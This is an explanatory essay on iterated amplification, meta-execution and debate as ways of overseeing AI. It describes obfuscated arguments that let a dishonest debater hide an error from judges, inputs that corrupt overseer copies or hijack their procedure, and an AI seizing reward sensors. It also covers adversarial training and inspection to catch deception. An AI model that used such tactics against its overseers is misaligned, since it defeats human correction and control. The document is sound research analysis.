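Christiano thought that reliability and security amplification could probably solve the problem, because developers can apply them to whole groups as well as to single agents. Several groups could work on the same question separately and compare their answers. A pattern that arose by chance in one group would probably not arise in the others, but one that exploits a weakness of the underlying agent could arise in all of them, and only security amplification would help against it. Christiano said that researchers mainly lacked tools for analysing such groups, and that better tools might reveal more problems. He still found the matter "pretty complicated and confusing".

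A later reader of Christiano's 2016 post asked why people rarely talked about security amplification and meta-execution any more. A commenter replied that both sounded like building a bureaucracy from many well-behaved agents, and that such a bureaucracy wouldn't necessarily behave well.

Defenders of amplification have answered this complaint in other forum discussions by arguing that real bureaucracies go wrong largely because their members compete for resources and power and don't share the organisation's goals. Copies of one careful person would share the same goals, and could watch for signs that the group was going wrong. They could also follow a much more elaborate procedure than human staff can, since developers only have to prepare one agent and then copy it.

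These answers address rivalry between copies better than they address ignorance. In Christiano's example of the two questions, the copies all mean well and don't compete, but the plan is harmful because nobody considered how the two questions would fit together. Meta-execution creates this ignorance by design. A good procedure could make copies check for dangerous combinations, but its designers would need to know what these look like.

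### Errors that nobody can find

A group can also reach a false conclusion because an argument is too large to check. This problem came up in research on debate, a training method in which two AI systems defend different answers and a human judge chooses between them. The debaters break their arguments into smaller and smaller claims, so that the judge has to examine only a few.

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on tests of this method with human debaters and judges. They found ways to counter several dishonest tactics, such as evasive answers and ambiguous language, but had no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, even when both debaters knew the conclusion was wrong.

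Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is extremely hard to factor. A quick test shows that the number has prime factors without revealing them. A dishonest debater who denies this can pick a number X and claim that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one claim is false, but the honest debater can't tell which without finding a factor. They didn't expect this example to defeat debate in practice, because a judge might learn that finding factors is much harder than running the test. But they could build similar arguments for all the physics questions they studied, including one about an iceberg and one about a ball on a string.

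Suppose an argument has 1,024 steps, the conclusion needs all of them, and exactly one is false. If each copy checks one step and the copies can't tell which is false, each can only report that its step is about 99.9% likely to be true. Every report is reasonable, yet the conclusion is certainly wrong. A copy higher in the tree that treats 99.9% as a yes will accept the conclusion.

Suppose the copies can settle whether a step is true, but only with a lot of work. If they check 100 steps chosen at random, they have about a 10% chance of finding the error. The other 90% of the time, the argument looks exactly like a sound one.

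The group could settle every step of an argument this short, but longer ones are easy to make. Splitting a claim in two, then splitting each part in two, and so on for 40 rounds gives about 1.1 trillion steps. With a budget of 10⁹ operations, the copies could look at fewer than one in a thousand of them. A larger budget doesn't remove the problem, since iterated amplification aims to approximate trees far too large for anyone to run. Barnes and Christiano therefore thought that obfuscated arguments might be an important limitation for amplification as well as for debate.

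The attack can succeed even if no copy reads anything that corrupts it. Every copy can stay honest and cooperative while the group wrongly concludes that a dangerous plan is safe.

The person who builds such an argument doesn't need to know where the error is either. Barnes and Christiano describe a general method. The debater picks a claim that is probably true if the answer being defended is right, and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the claim is true and that it supports the answer, then repeats this many times. If the answer is wrong, the argument will rest on many false claims that sound reasonable.

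Barnes and Christiano looked for features that would distinguish obfuscated arguments from honest ones. Obfuscated arguments are long and depend on many steps, but honest ones can be too. The two honest arguments they partly wrote out each had around 30 claims before half the tree was complete. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single claim to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. Obfuscated arguments also don't follow the reasoning that led the debater to a belief, but the same can be true of honest arguments, because experts often know things from long experience and have to construct a separate argument to convince a layperson.

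Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust two sorts of argument: those small enough for random checks to find a single flaw, and those robust enough to stay correct unless they contain many flaws. If an argument fails only when at least 10% of its steps are wrong, then checking 50 random steps of a failed argument will expose at least one error more than 99% of the time. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified by either sort.

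### Making the arguer find the mistake

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that the honest side no longer has to locate the error. One AI, the prover, defends an answer by splitting it into subclaims. The other AI, the estimator, only says how likely the subclaims are to be true, separately and in combination. The prover then picks a subclaim, says whether the estimate for it is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim in turn. In the last round, a human judges a small claim directly. The prover scores points by correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors, with more points for larger errors.

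Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator can say that exactly one is false and give each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 points when the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. Its average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Under the older rules, the estimator's side would have had to guess which subclaim was false, with a one-in-ten chance of being right.

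The rules also have to stop a dishonest estimator from calling every true claim unlikely. An honest prover can keep picking the subclaim with the worst estimate and splitting it further. Eventually the estimator either contradicts its earlier estimates or faces human judgment. The points at stake grow with each round, so the estimator then loses more than it gained from its earlier lies.

The guarantee for an honest prover has two main conditions. The prover must know the answers to all the subclaims it uses, and its argument must be stable. An argument has stability ρ if its conclusion changes with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε. A small ρ means that scattered errors have little effect on the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. A quarter of those favourable studies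 would have to be wrong before they stopped being a majority, which gives ρ = 4.

How much the new rules help depends on the argument's stability. An argument that splits each claim into ten subclaims, three times over, ends in 1,000 small claims. Under the older rules, an honest side that challenges claims at random would catch a single error about once in 1,000 debates. Under the new rules, the number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal is on the order of ρ³. If all the subclaims are true and each claim holds until five of its ten subclaims fail, ρ is 2 and the number is about 8. If every claim needs all ten, ρ is 10 and the number is again about 1,000.

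The new rules therefore help most with robust arguments, which were already easier to check. Delicate arguments make the method less useful but no less safe, because the estimator can defeat a false argument whether or not it is stable, but some correct arguments that lack stability also lose. For mathematics, where one bad step can ruin a proof, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply proofs for a computer to check, and keep the new rules for less exact claims.

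The theorem also doesn't show that developers can train a suitable estimator. The proof shows only that one exists, by describing a procedure that nobody could run because it consults the true answers. The estimator may need only moderately more computation than the prover, but its size grows by a factor of eight with each extra subclaim per split. Ten subclaims multiply the size by about a billion, so the prover has to split claims into only a few parts at a time. The first version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which three researchers found and corrected before joining as authors.

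In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, the post that announced Brown-Cohen and Irving's (2025) result, Barnes was very impressed by the technical work but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split questions up. Early experience supports her caution. Researchers who trained language models under these rules saw the method fail, and attributed this to a mismatch between the theory's guarantees and how such models learn.

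Christiano's copies could borrow the main idea by reporting how likely each step of an argument is, tracking how the doubts add up, and rejecting a long argument unless its supplier can show where their estimates are wrong. This would help keep the group from being fooled, but it wouldn't protect a copy from being corrupted. The last round of the debate relies on human judgment, and the small claim that reaches the human could itself be an attack. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human errors and information hidden in subclaims among the unsolved problems. The UK AI Security Institute's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) also treats the two dangers separately, listing a solution to obfuscated arguments and good human input as distinct requirements.

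## The rival approach: let the overseer see more and secure the system by other means

Dividing an input may deprive the overseer of much of its judgment and still let an attack through. Developers could instead let the overseer read whole inputs and protect the system in other ways. William Saunders compared the two options in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*. His low-bandwidth overseer is the restricted one described earlier. His high-bandwidth overseer has 15 minutes to a day for each task, in which it can read the input and the other copies' answers.

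### What each overseer offers

A high-bandwidth overseer keeps a person's common sense, including about what other people want. An AI trained on such overseers would approach problems roughly as humans do, so Saunders expected its solutions to be easier to understand and less likely to contain strange surprises. He also thought developers could build some version of this system immediately. The main uncertainty was whether people could split up hard work, for example whether a group could solve a problem from a mathematics textbook if none of them knew the subject and each had 15 minutes with the book.

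The low-bandwidth version needs much more preparation. Before training starts, researchers have to define corrigibility precisely and learn to divide tasks without losing it, in addition to the work on philosophical questions mentioned earlier. A high-bandwidth system can leave some of this work until it is running. For example, copies could summarise the considerations relevant to a decision for a capable person, who may decide well without an explicit theory of decision-making.

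Saunders argued that with a low-bandwidth overseer, the AI learns a method of reasoning that people have first worked out explicitly, instead of learning to reason from humans. He illustrated the difference with a game Christiano had played to identify pictures, in which two debaters argue about an image that the judge can't see. One says it shows a cat because it has pointy ears, and supports this by saying that two lines meeting at 60 degrees separate the left ear from the background. The claims get smaller until the debaters disagree about a single pixel, which the judge may look at. After three rounds, Christiano believed that an honest debater could win quite easily. The method may give the right answer, but it doesn't use the human ability to recognise a cat, so people can no longer hope on that basis that the AI will think in familiar ways.

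The high-bandwidth version is less secure. If an input corrupts one copy, that copy can pass the input on to other copies, which will read all of it and may be corrupted too.

Saunders warned against counting the advantages of both versions together. A reader may find the high-bandwidth version plausible and then be further reassured by Christiano's confidence, which was mainly about the low-bandwidth version. Saunders became more nervous about the whole approach after he separated the two.

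Experiments with high-bandwidth oversight can still provide evidence about the low-bandwidth version. If people can't divide tasks into large pieces, they can't divide them into small ones either, and if they can, they may be able to divide each piece again. Saunders therefore thought these experiments were worth running, and that high-bandwidth oversight might serve as a stopgap for limited tasks over a limited time.

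A stopgap could also make matters worse. In a discussion of objections to Christiano's programme, one commenter worried that the high-bandwidth version would look safe even if nobody solved the problem of attacks on the overseer. A government at war or a company under pressure from competitors might then dismiss that problem as obscure and use the system anyway.

### Noticing an attack

Reading more can itself improve security. Copies that use messages and pointers can carry out any computation, and another commenter in the same discussion warned that an attacker could send an input that leads them to run a program of the attacker's choosing. Each copy would perform one innocent-looking step, and together the steps would produce the result the attacker wanted. Similarly, attackers who can't add their own code to an ordinary program sometimes take it over by running fragments of its existing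 code in a new order.

The commenter also credited Saunders with the point that restricting what each copy sees may make such inputs harder to detect. Someone who read the whole input might notice at once that a request for a recipe contained pages of coded instructions. Dividing the input therefore helps against text that corrupts its reader, but it can make text that misuses the procedure harder to defend against.

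Colleagues can also protect an overseer who reads everything. In *AMA* (2021), a reader worried that the human in HCH would pursue their own goals. Christiano replied that the overseer would be a working process rather than an isolated person, with contractors discussing difficult cases with each other and with the people who design the training. If a model's outputs offered the contractors payments or threatened them, the developers would flag the model and coach the staff. This should work against bribes and threats, which the target usually recognises. It offers less protection against a subtle argument, because people who have been persuaded have no reason to report it.

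AI assistants could help with the subtler cases. In a later discussion of OpenAI's plans, an OpenAI researcher hoped to train AI systems to report every problem they knew of in another system's work. The researcher wanted to know whether a capable AI could slip harmful code past a motivated human who had help from an equally capable AI. In this arrangement, the overseer reads the whole program and relies on a good AI adviser for protection.

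### Training the model against its worst inputs

The main alternative to a secure overseer is a trained model that is more robust than the overseer it learned from. Saunders reported that Christiano thought this might be possible. Developers would accept an overseer with weaknesses and use separate techniques to improve the model's behaviour on the inputs where it does worst.

Ordinary training mostly improves average behaviour, so it can leave rare but disastrous failures in place. In adversarial training, a person or another program searches for inputs that make the model fail, and developers then train the model on those inputs.

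Christiano described the goal formally using a test A, which determines whether a response to an input x is acceptable. The developers want a model f for which A(x, f(x)) holds for every possible x. Christiano expected this to be feasible only if the test is in some sense easy to pass. The standard would have to be modest, such as not acting against the user, rather than giving a good answer to every question.

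A search for actual inputs can miss some failures. For example, a model might behave well until it sees proof of some future event, and nobody can produce that proof today. "Relaxed" adversarial training is meant to catch such failures by letting the searcher describe a kind of situation without constructing an example. The overseer then has to judge how the model would behave in that situation, which probably requires tools for examining the model's internals.

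In another forum discussion, a researcher outlined how such inspection could fit into iterated amplification. Write M for the model and Amp(M) for the human working with copies of it. Training reduces the average difference between their answers,

L = E[‖M(x) − Amp(M)(x)‖],

where E stands for the average over questions x. At intervals, Amp(M) also examines the model's internals and checks that they are understandable and acceptable. Training changes a model gradually, so the researcher expected that some earlier version, with help, could always inspect the current one. If a model fails, the developers can find the last sound version by repeatedly halving the range of candidates. With 1,024 saved versions, that takes about ten inspections, provided that every version after the first bad one is also bad.

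When asked how the inspector could be sure of catching every attack, the researcher called this "the hard part" and said it was still unsolved. Ruling out one class of attacks achieves little if others remain. The researcher therefore proposed that the inspector approve only models it can verify as transparent. This would be safe if the verification were sound, but researchers would first have to learn what a transparent model looks like.

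The other participant also doubted that training will always be gradual. People sometimes see where a series of improvements is leading and skip the intermediate steps, and a future training method might produce similar jumps. The inspector could then have to inspect a model much more capable than any version it had approved.

In 2021 Christiano wanted more theoretical work on worst-case training and on mathematically proving properties of neural networks. But he admitted that practical work on such proofs had run into a lot of trouble, and that he should probably think it more likely to be a dead end.

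Worst-case training still relies on someone's judgment. If the test A is a person who reads the input, an attack that corrupts that person can make a terrible response look acceptable. The method has an advantage only where bad behaviour is easier to recognise than the attack that causes it. For example, an inspector might see that a model is planning to deceive its users without reading the message that prompted the plan.

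### Why the judge may still need to be secure

How much an overseer's weaknesses matter depends on how the model learns from the overseer. A model that imitates the amplified human copies that human's ordinary mistakes, but training doesn't search for new ones. If the model is instead rewarded for approved answers, a strong search could again exploit the overseer's flaws. For this reason, the researcher who proposed the inspections was more reluctant than Christiano to move away from imitation.

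Christiano suggested limiting the search by keeping the model close to an imitation of the overseer. One way is a "quantilizer", which chooses at random from the best-scoring portion of the imitation's answers rather than taking the single best. If it chooses from the top 1%, it can make any answer at most 100 times as likely as before. An attack that made up one in a million of the original answers would then appear at most once in 10,000 answers. However, the system no longer finds the very best plans, and a less cautious competitor may find them.

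Christiano's larger objection to relying on such limits was that developers would have to fix the overseer's weaknesses anyway. He thought a competitive system would need to search many possible actions for the highest-scoring one, both in training and in use. Amplification also searches, because it extends the searches that individual people make. Both kinds of search can find options that exploit the scorer's weaknesses. Christiano hoped to fix those weaknesses mostly through security amplification.

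A commenter replied that a search run by the overseer is safer than one run by a training algorithm. The overseer knows the situation and can decide how many options to consider and which kinds to avoid, while the designers of a training algorithm have to choose precautions in advance and apply the same ones everywhere. This flexibility makes the problem less severe, but an overseer who can be corrupted may also be a poor judge of which options are dangerous to consider.

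Christiano later described a similar tension over whether overseers should see the results of an AI's actions. An overseer who judges only the proposed plan may miss consequences that the AI knows about, which would put the system at a disadvantage. Judging the results avoids that problem, but an AI can then earn the highest reward by seizing the sensors or the computers that record the reward. Christiano leaned towards judging only the plan. He didn't think either problem was a huge issue at the time, but he expected the risk of a takeover to become large eventually.

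### Which version could compete

A safe system is of limited use if developers choose a more capable one instead. The researcher who outlined the inspections thought a low-bandwidth overseer was "unlikely to be competitive", though it would be nice if it worked. They preferred to filter strange inputs out of the tree of humans, and expected people to leave the process quite early. Once the model had learned to divide questions, it could consult copies of itself without a human in charge. Another participant recalled that Christiano was still evenly split between the two kinds of overseer when he last discussed the choice.

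A critic of Christiano's programme argued that breaking tasks into small enough pieces might keep a system aligned, and leaving them whole might let it match the best performance, but that no version seemed to do both. Christiano replied that he was trying to match only particular training methods, such as learning by trial and error, not every way of making an AI more capable. He treated a human translator as an outside source of information that might be harmful. Any developer who learns from such a source has to handle that risk, whatever kind of AI they build.

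That reply narrows what the low-bandwidth version has to achieve, but it may not satisfy a developer choosing between products. If the rival system has learned from whole sentences, users will still compare the two systems' translations without asking how each system learned to translate.

### Christiano's later note and the loss of interest

Christiano later added a note to his 2016 proposal. He still found the basic approach to security amplification plausible, but it was now clear to him that meta-execution alone "can't work". He did not explain why in the note or say what else the method would need.

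Christiano's later remarks don't settle the matter. He listed the steps that led to "a clear picture of the limits of iterated amplification" among the work he was most proud of, but he didn't connect those limits to meta-execution. In the later discussion of OpenAI's plans, he thought neither debate nor iterated amplification was likely to scale indefinitely without major conceptual progress. He named obfuscated arguments, whose errors nobody can locate, as a big part of the obstacle. That problem concerns the whole family of methods, and he didn't offer it as an explanation of the note.

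AI companies' plans have come to treat good oversight and robustness as separate jobs. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan lists robust training separately from amplified oversight, which means using AI to help people judge an AI's work. The OpenAI researcher expected similar oversight methods to play a large part in aligning AI systems that carry out safety research. The core parts of the researcher's plan also included adversarial training and testing, and tools for understanding models' internals.

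People had almost stopped discussing meta-execution. The reader who asked why had searched LessWrong for "meta-execution" and "security amplification" and found one passing reference to either term in the previous three years.

Interest in dividing up tasks lasted much longer than interest in restricting what each copy may read. In the discussion of OpenAI's plans, Christiano said that many people were working on methods that split up tasks, and that these methods were a core part of the default approach at all the leading labs. His main regret was working on them too early, with GPT-3, because they benefit greatly from larger models.

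## What dividing the work costs

A person reads a twenty-word sentence in a few seconds, but copies that may each open only a word or two have to exchange many questions to work out its meaning. Christiano and his critics disagree about how serious this is. Dividing the work requires more computation, measured as the number of steps in a run. It also makes training harder, because a model has to learn the small tasks that the division creates, and it leaves some work that the copies can't do however many steps they take. Christiano expects training to absorb most of the computation. He accepts some loss of ability and treats training difficulty as a limit on the whole approach.

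### Counting the questions in one sentence

In Christiano's treatment of Wei Dai's sentence about the undisciplined children, a copy tries every way of splitting a phrase in two and asks about both halves. The agents that receive those questions do the same. Christiano wrote in the discussion of *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* that working through the whole tree is "exponentially slow". He gave no figures, but his procedure is regular enough that they can be calculated.

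A single word takes one question. A two-word phrase takes three, one about the phrase and one about each word. For a phrase of n words, every shorter length turns up twice among the halves, once on the left of a cut and once on the right. If T(n) is the number of questions, then

T(n) = 1 + 2[T(1) + T(2) + … + T(n − 1)].

Each extra word therefore triples the total number of questions, so T(n) = 3ⁿ⁻¹. Twenty words take 3¹⁹ questions, or about 1.16 billion. Christiano's example budget was 10⁹ operations. Sending a question uses one operation, so the run would stop before the copies had finished asking about phrases.

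Nearly all of these questions are repeats. The sentence has 21 boundaries, counting the ones before the first word and after the last. Any two boundaries mark off a phrase, which gives 210 distinct phrases. Any three mark off a phrase and a place to split it, which gives 1,330 splits. Without sharing, the copies would ask about each phrase 5.5 million times on average.

| Words in the sentence | Phrase questions if copies share nothing | Distinct phrases | Distinct splits |
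|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19,683 | 55 | 165 |
| 20 | 1.16 billion | 210 | 1,330 |
| 40 | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 820 | 10,660 |

### Sharing answers

Ought describes how a system can avoid the repeats. It saves every response with the input that produced it, and looks for a saved response before it calls a worker. Reusing responses is valid because, under Christiano's rule, messages never change. If [a] stands for "children in his class", it will always stand for those words, so an answer about [a] can't go out of date. If copies could overwrite messages, the system would have to check whether [a] had changed since the last answer. The agents don't change either, so a question to a new agent never depends on an earlier conversation.

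Closed pointers make saved responses even more useful. In Ought's example, a worker finds the length of a list, [#1]. The worker asks whether the list is empty and, if so, replies with zero. Otherwise the worker asks for the rest of the list, then for its length, and adds one. The worker never sees what is in the list during these steps. Once the system has saved the worker's choices for empty and non-empty lists, it can find the length of any list without asking a worker again.

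For the sentence, the system also has to recognise when two labels stand for the same words. Copies reach "children in his" through many sequences of cuts, and each copy may have its own label for the phrase. An ordinary program can compare the stored words without showing them to any copy, as long as the system always stores the same list in the same way.

Sharing answers makes the system less secure. A wrong answer about one word would go directly into all 19 splits that have that word as one half, and from there into longer phrases. Saving a single answer also removes the random variation that Christiano wanted as a defence against magic phrases, and it prevents several copies from voting on the answer. The system could instead save three separately worded answers to each question, which would triple the work but still take far less than answering 1.16 billion questions.

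### Combining meanings and reading out the answer

At each of the 1,330 splits, copies have to combine two meanings. If each phrase keeps its three most plausible meanings, every split produces nine pairs, for a total of 11,970 pairs in the whole sentence. To judge a pair, copies may have to ask what would follow if the combined statement were true, or how else someone might have expressed it. At 100 operations a pair, one sentence takes about 1.2 million operations, well within the budget of 10⁹.

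This estimate depends on the copies discarding unlikely meanings. If every word had two possible meanings and the copies kept them all, there would be 2²⁰ combinations, or more than a million, for just one way of grouping the words. Keeping only the most likely meanings avoids this growth, but the copies may discard a meaning that the rest of the sentence would have made likely. They could lose the second reading of Wei Dai's sentence this way.

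Reading out the answer takes less work. The procedure described earlier needs four questions to isolate a character and get its code. A typical letter's code has seven binary digits, each needing three more questions, and a last question confirms that nothing is left. That makes 26 questions for a letter, and about 2,700 for a reply as long as the original 105-character sentence. The number grows only in proportion to the length of the reply, and reusing saved answers reduces it, because the code for "e" is always the same.

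Many copies can also work at once. Twenty words can be cut at most 19 times in a row, so the waiting time need not grow as fast as the total work. Ought adds that a system could postpone a subtask until another step needs its result. With sharing, the work for a single sentence is therefore manageable. The amount of work becomes a serious problem again when copies divide their own decisions as carefully as they divide the text.

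The added level of indirection multiplies the number of actions. Ought explains that each change to a workspace, which one worker used to choose, now requires a whole tree of workspaces. If a run takes 1,000 actions and a team needs 1,000 actions to choose each of them, the total is a million. Dividing the team's choices in the same way raises the total to 10⁹, which is the entire budget in Christiano's example.

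### Dividing more finely in each round

Christiano answers that no single run has to do all of this work, because copies can divide sentences into words in one round and messages into sentences in another. Developers train a fast model on the whole system's behaviour, including how it handles a single sentence by dividing it into words. In the next round, copies divide a message into sentences and give each one to this model. If training has worked, the model treats each sentence as carefully as the earlier copies did, although the copies in each run divide text only once.

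Training a model after each layer can greatly reduce the computation needed. Together, the three layers of 1,000 actions each take 10⁹ operations. If developers train a model after each layer and need 10,000 example runs each time, training takes 3 × 10,000 × 1,000 operations, or 30 million. The model can then answer new inputs in one step. In a May 2018 talk, Ought made the same point with a tree that doubles at each round. Without training, the tree has on the order of 2ⁿ agents after n rounds, but if developers train a model between rounds, they never have to run more than a few agents together.

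OpenAI followed a different order in its implementation of amplification. It began with small tasks that a person could demonstrate. Its example is judging whether one line of a log file is suspicious. It then moved to slightly larger tasks, which people split into pieces that the model had already learned to handle. This order is compatible with Christiano's plan, because a model can't replace a team that reads sentences carefully until it has learned what the team does with words. The model therefore has to learn to handle small pieces before the system can handle long messages better.

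Training has to replace whole branches of the tree for this to work. A model that goes straight from a phrase to its meaning, for example, removes the need to ask any of the questions below that phrase. Ought points out that automating 90% of the steps isn't enough when the number of steps grows exponentially. In the example without sharing, that would leave about 116 million questions, and a person who answered one a minute would need more than 900 years of full-time work.

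Ought was willing to specify exponentially large computations because it never planned to run them directly. It saw this as its main advantage over older AI research, which had tried and failed to write down the rules of reasoning explicitly. But it also said that some domains would "almost certainly resist efficient distillation". The amount of training data must not grow exponentially either, and Ought left open whether that could be avoided. My figure of 10,000 runs would be far too low for a skill that a model can barely learn.

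### Subtasks that a model can learn

Christiano put no limit on the computation in the full tree, which he expected to be "exorbitant". But he required that learning all the subtasks not be much harder than learning the original task, which is all an ordinary model has to learn. If division creates subtasks that no model can learn, the fast model never matches the tree, and the developers are left with a procedure that takes too much computation to run.

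He considered this a general restriction on iterated amplification and wrote that the approach would be mostly trivial without it. A large enough tree of people could do all the research needed to build an aligned AI, build the AI, and give it the original question. The restriction rules this out because a model would have to learn every step of that research.

Wei Dai's translation example suggests that the restriction is severe, since copies that work on small pieces would have to learn explicit linguistics. Ought's talk supports part of this argument, describing the search for the right way to divide language understanding as "substantially harder" than understanding the language. Later progress in language models doesn't settle the matter, because Wei Dai's argument concerns whatever skills models can only just learn at a given time. If dividing such a skill requires something harder,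 the divided system will fall behind its competitors again.

In Wei Dai's molecule example, the copies would apparently have to simulate quantum mechanics, or even discover it first. A direct simulation of n interacting particles with two states each must track 2ⁿ numbers, which is more than 10⁹ for just 30 particles. Christiano agreed that the exponential tree would solve the problem easily, but the difficulty comes from the training between rounds, because many branches "will get stuck" when the model can't learn to handle them.

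Christiano replied that the copies can look for whatever pattern the ordinary model uses. This avoids the quantum mechanics but makes some trial and error unavoidable. If someone seals a random circuit of 20 logic gates in a box and reveals only its inputs and outputs, even a careful investigator eventually has to guess and check. He also thought that acting on an unexplained pattern could be consistent with good intentions, since a loyal human assistant who noticed the pattern without knowing its cause would do the same.

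This reply answers the objection about training, but it loses some of the security that dividing the work was supposed to provide, because nobody can check an unexplained rule step by step. Christiano thought the main danger was a rule that itself plans towards some goal, and he expected such a rule to have an internal structure that the copies could find. He was still working on this problem.

Wei Dai then asked why the copies should search for such rules. He suggested that the overseer could instead train separate models on the measurements, examine them with the available tools, and let the copies consult them in the next round. Christiano agreed that the final scheme probably wouldn't duplicate this work, though he thought there were more natural ways to combine the methods. He added that the copies would probably still have to reproduce or verify most of what a model does implicitly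 to oversee it. The copies might not have to derive the pattern from physics, but they would need enough skill to judge whether relying on it is safe.

### How saving computation can reduce ability

When the copies stop seeing whole sentences, they lose some of their skill at translation, and more computation does not automatically restore it. *Universality and security amplification* describes the loss as growing over the rounds. Translations get worse at first, and after enough rounds the agent may know no French and only be able to recommend a dictionary. Dividing the work more finely in each round keeps the computation manageable, but the agent loses more skill unless it learns to recover it from outside sources.

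Sharing involves a similar trade-off. The figure of 210 phrase questions is correct only if a phrase has the same possible meanings wherever it occurs. Translators rely on the surrounding words, and copies could include some of these in their questions, behind pointers or in view. If each question also specifies the neighbouring half of the split, the number of distinct questions rises to about 2,660. If it specifies the whole sequence of cuts that led to the phrase, no two questions are the same, and the number returns to 1.16 billion.

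Including the neighbouring half takes little computation, but a copy that opens it sees more of the sentence, and possibly more of an attack. Leaving the context out saves computation and limits what an attacker can show to any one copy, but it gives up the judgment that Wei Dai wanted to preserve. The amount of context needed varies by task and can't be determined by counting steps.

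## Whether useful work can be done when nobody sees the whole

Wei Dai expected divided work to be worse because it loses tacit knowledge, while Christiano expected large groups of copies to make up for much of the loss. Christiano had proposed testing whether people who judge arguments abstractly do at least as well as people who look at the material directly. Researchers have since tried dividing work among people and, more recently, among language models, using millions of calls.

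### Trials with people

The earliest trials were Christiano's own. His dwimmer program saves a person's commands as rules for answering later questions. A user who finds a wrong step can delete the rule behind it and enter a different command. In his notes on *dwimmer*, Christiano calls it a rough prototype and warns that almost nothing works at first, because each user has to fill the database that holds all its knowledge. The notes include no success rates and no comparison with ordinary programming. His optimism after the project therefore rests on his own impression of using a scheme he had designed.

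Ought worked on a larger scale. It first had groups of people split up tasks to produce an answer, then switched in 2019 to having groups check an expert's answer piece by piece. By October of that year, more than 60 participants were working a combined total of more than 150 hours a week.

*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Saunders et al., 2020) is the experiment closest to Christiano's test. Ought ran it with human participants only. Owain Evans, who worked on it, described the aim as learning whether iterated amplification, debate and related methods are viable.

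An expert read a whole film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that the expert was at least 90% confident was true, or at least 90% confident was false. The expert then built a case for the claim from subclaims and short quotations, even if the claim was false. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. Judges saw one step without the others and estimated how likely it was to hold. For example, one judge might assess whether some quotations supported a subclaim, while another assessed whether the subclaims, if true, supported the main claim. At least four people judged every step, and a claim passed only if all of its steps did.

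When judges saw only the claim, this procedure classified 55% of claims correctly. It got 65% right when judges also saw quotations for the main claim, and 69% (34 of 49) when the case also had subclaims. Calling every claim false would have scored about 51%. The last increase is too small to show that adding subclaims helped, and some judges in that version also had more text to read.

The scores depend heavily on the rule for combining the judges' estimates. Ought chose this rule after seeing the data, separately for each version, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping more than 80% of the accepted claims true. For the deepest version, the chosen rule came close to trusting only the most pessimistic judge of each step. Two other rules lowered the accuracy to 59% and 55%. Under the chosen rule, the judges accepted only one of the 25 false claims but rejected 14 of the 24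 true ones. An overseer with this record would seldom approve something false, but it would reject more than half of what it should approve.

Experts who had read the whole review supplied the correct answers, so the experiment could show only how far divided judgment falls short of a full reading, not that it is better than direct judgment. Even with a rule fitted afterwards, the judges disagreed with the experts on 15 of 49 claims, so their accuracy was well below the standard Christiano had set.

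Many of the mistakes fit Wei Dai's argument. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "rich kids" and "brats", which could describe teenagers. A reader of the full review would have known that the critic meant immature adults, since one of them had finished college. But the evidence was scattered through the text, and the second expert could not fit it into a short quotation. In another review, a paragraph listed the main character's many small humiliations. The paragraph as a whole was favourable, but no single sentence in it conveyed much about the film's quality.

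Other mistakes are less damaging to Christiano's view. Judges rejected twelve true claims under one of the rules, and eight of those rejections were due in large part to errors by the experts who had written the claims or built the cases. Many steps were also still complicated. In one case, the subclaims established that a critic was glad a banned film was spreading and that the film made political statements. The judges accepted that the critic was glad the political statements were spreading, when the critic cared about the film's artistic treatment of history. Dividing the argument into smaller steps might have exposed the error, and Ought expected larger trees to help in general.

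However, larger trees would need a more lenient rule for passing a claim. If judges approve each sound step 90% of the time, a true claim with four steps passes about 66% of the time, and one with 30 steps about 4% of the time. Checking was already laborious, since the deepest version needed about 32 judgments to assess each claim about a single-page review.

The judges had an easier task than Christiano's copies would. They could read up to about 600 characters of evidence, or roughly 100 words, whereas Saunders had worked out that a restricted overseer might read two to eight words. More importantly, the people who divided each case had read the whole review. In a meta-execution run, nobody would have read the whole, so the copies would also need to find the right quotations and subclaims. The claims were favourable too, because the experts were Ought employees instructed to choose claims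 that suited a two-layer case.

The modest results do not refute Christiano either. In a forum discussion, one participant pointed out that Ought chose tasks whose success would support an argument for safety, rather than tasks whose failure would show that dividing work is hopeless. A tree with five steps is also far smaller than the ones Christiano had in mind.

### Models that call themselves on parts of an input

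Language models removed the limit on the number of workers. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a system that lets a model work on an input without reading it from start to finish. The system stores the input as a variable in a programming environment, and this variable serves the same purpose as Christiano's pointer. The system tells the model only such things as the input's length and how it begins. The model then writes short programs that search the input, split it up and send the parts to other model calls. The programs store the answers in further variables.

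The main tests used GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, with the cheaper GPT-5-mini reading the parts. The table gives average scores out of 100 and the average cost of a run. To answer an OOLONG question, the model must classify almost every line of a long list and add up the results. For OOLONG-Pairs, it must compare almost every pair of lines. The BrowseComp-Plus questions have answers scattered among 1,000 documents, far more text than GPT-5 can take in at once.

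| Task | Length in tokens | GPT-5 reads everything | GPT-5 searches the stored input alone | GPT-5 also calls other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOLONG | 131,000 | 44.0 ($0.14) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 56.0 ($0.43) |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 32,000 | 0.1 ($0.16) | 43.9 ($0.69) | 58.0 ($0.33) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 6–11 million | 0 (too long) | 88.0 ($0.44) | 91.3 ($0.99) |

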